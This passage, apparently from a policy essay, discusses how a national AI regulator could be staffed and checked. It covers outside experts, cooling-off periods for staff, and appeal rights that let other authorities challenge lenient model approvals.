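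Outside experts would help a regulator that can't match the companies' salaries. The regulator should choose and pay them itself, and make them disclose their financial interests. Barring the regulator's staff from joining an AI company soon after they leave would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but a ban lasting years would deter many of the best candidates. Six months or a year might be a reasonable compromise.

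Appeals are the best protection for a company that the government dislikes. In June 2026, days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's chief executive called for a government power to block dangerous models, along with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But if only companies can appeal, a regulator that fears losing in court has a reason to approve whatever they submit. The BCR procedure partly corrects this by letting another authority challenge a lenient decision. A national AI law could similarly let a state attorney general or a public advocate ask a court to send an approval back if the regulator had ignored a minimum standard or given no reason for accepting a weaker rule.
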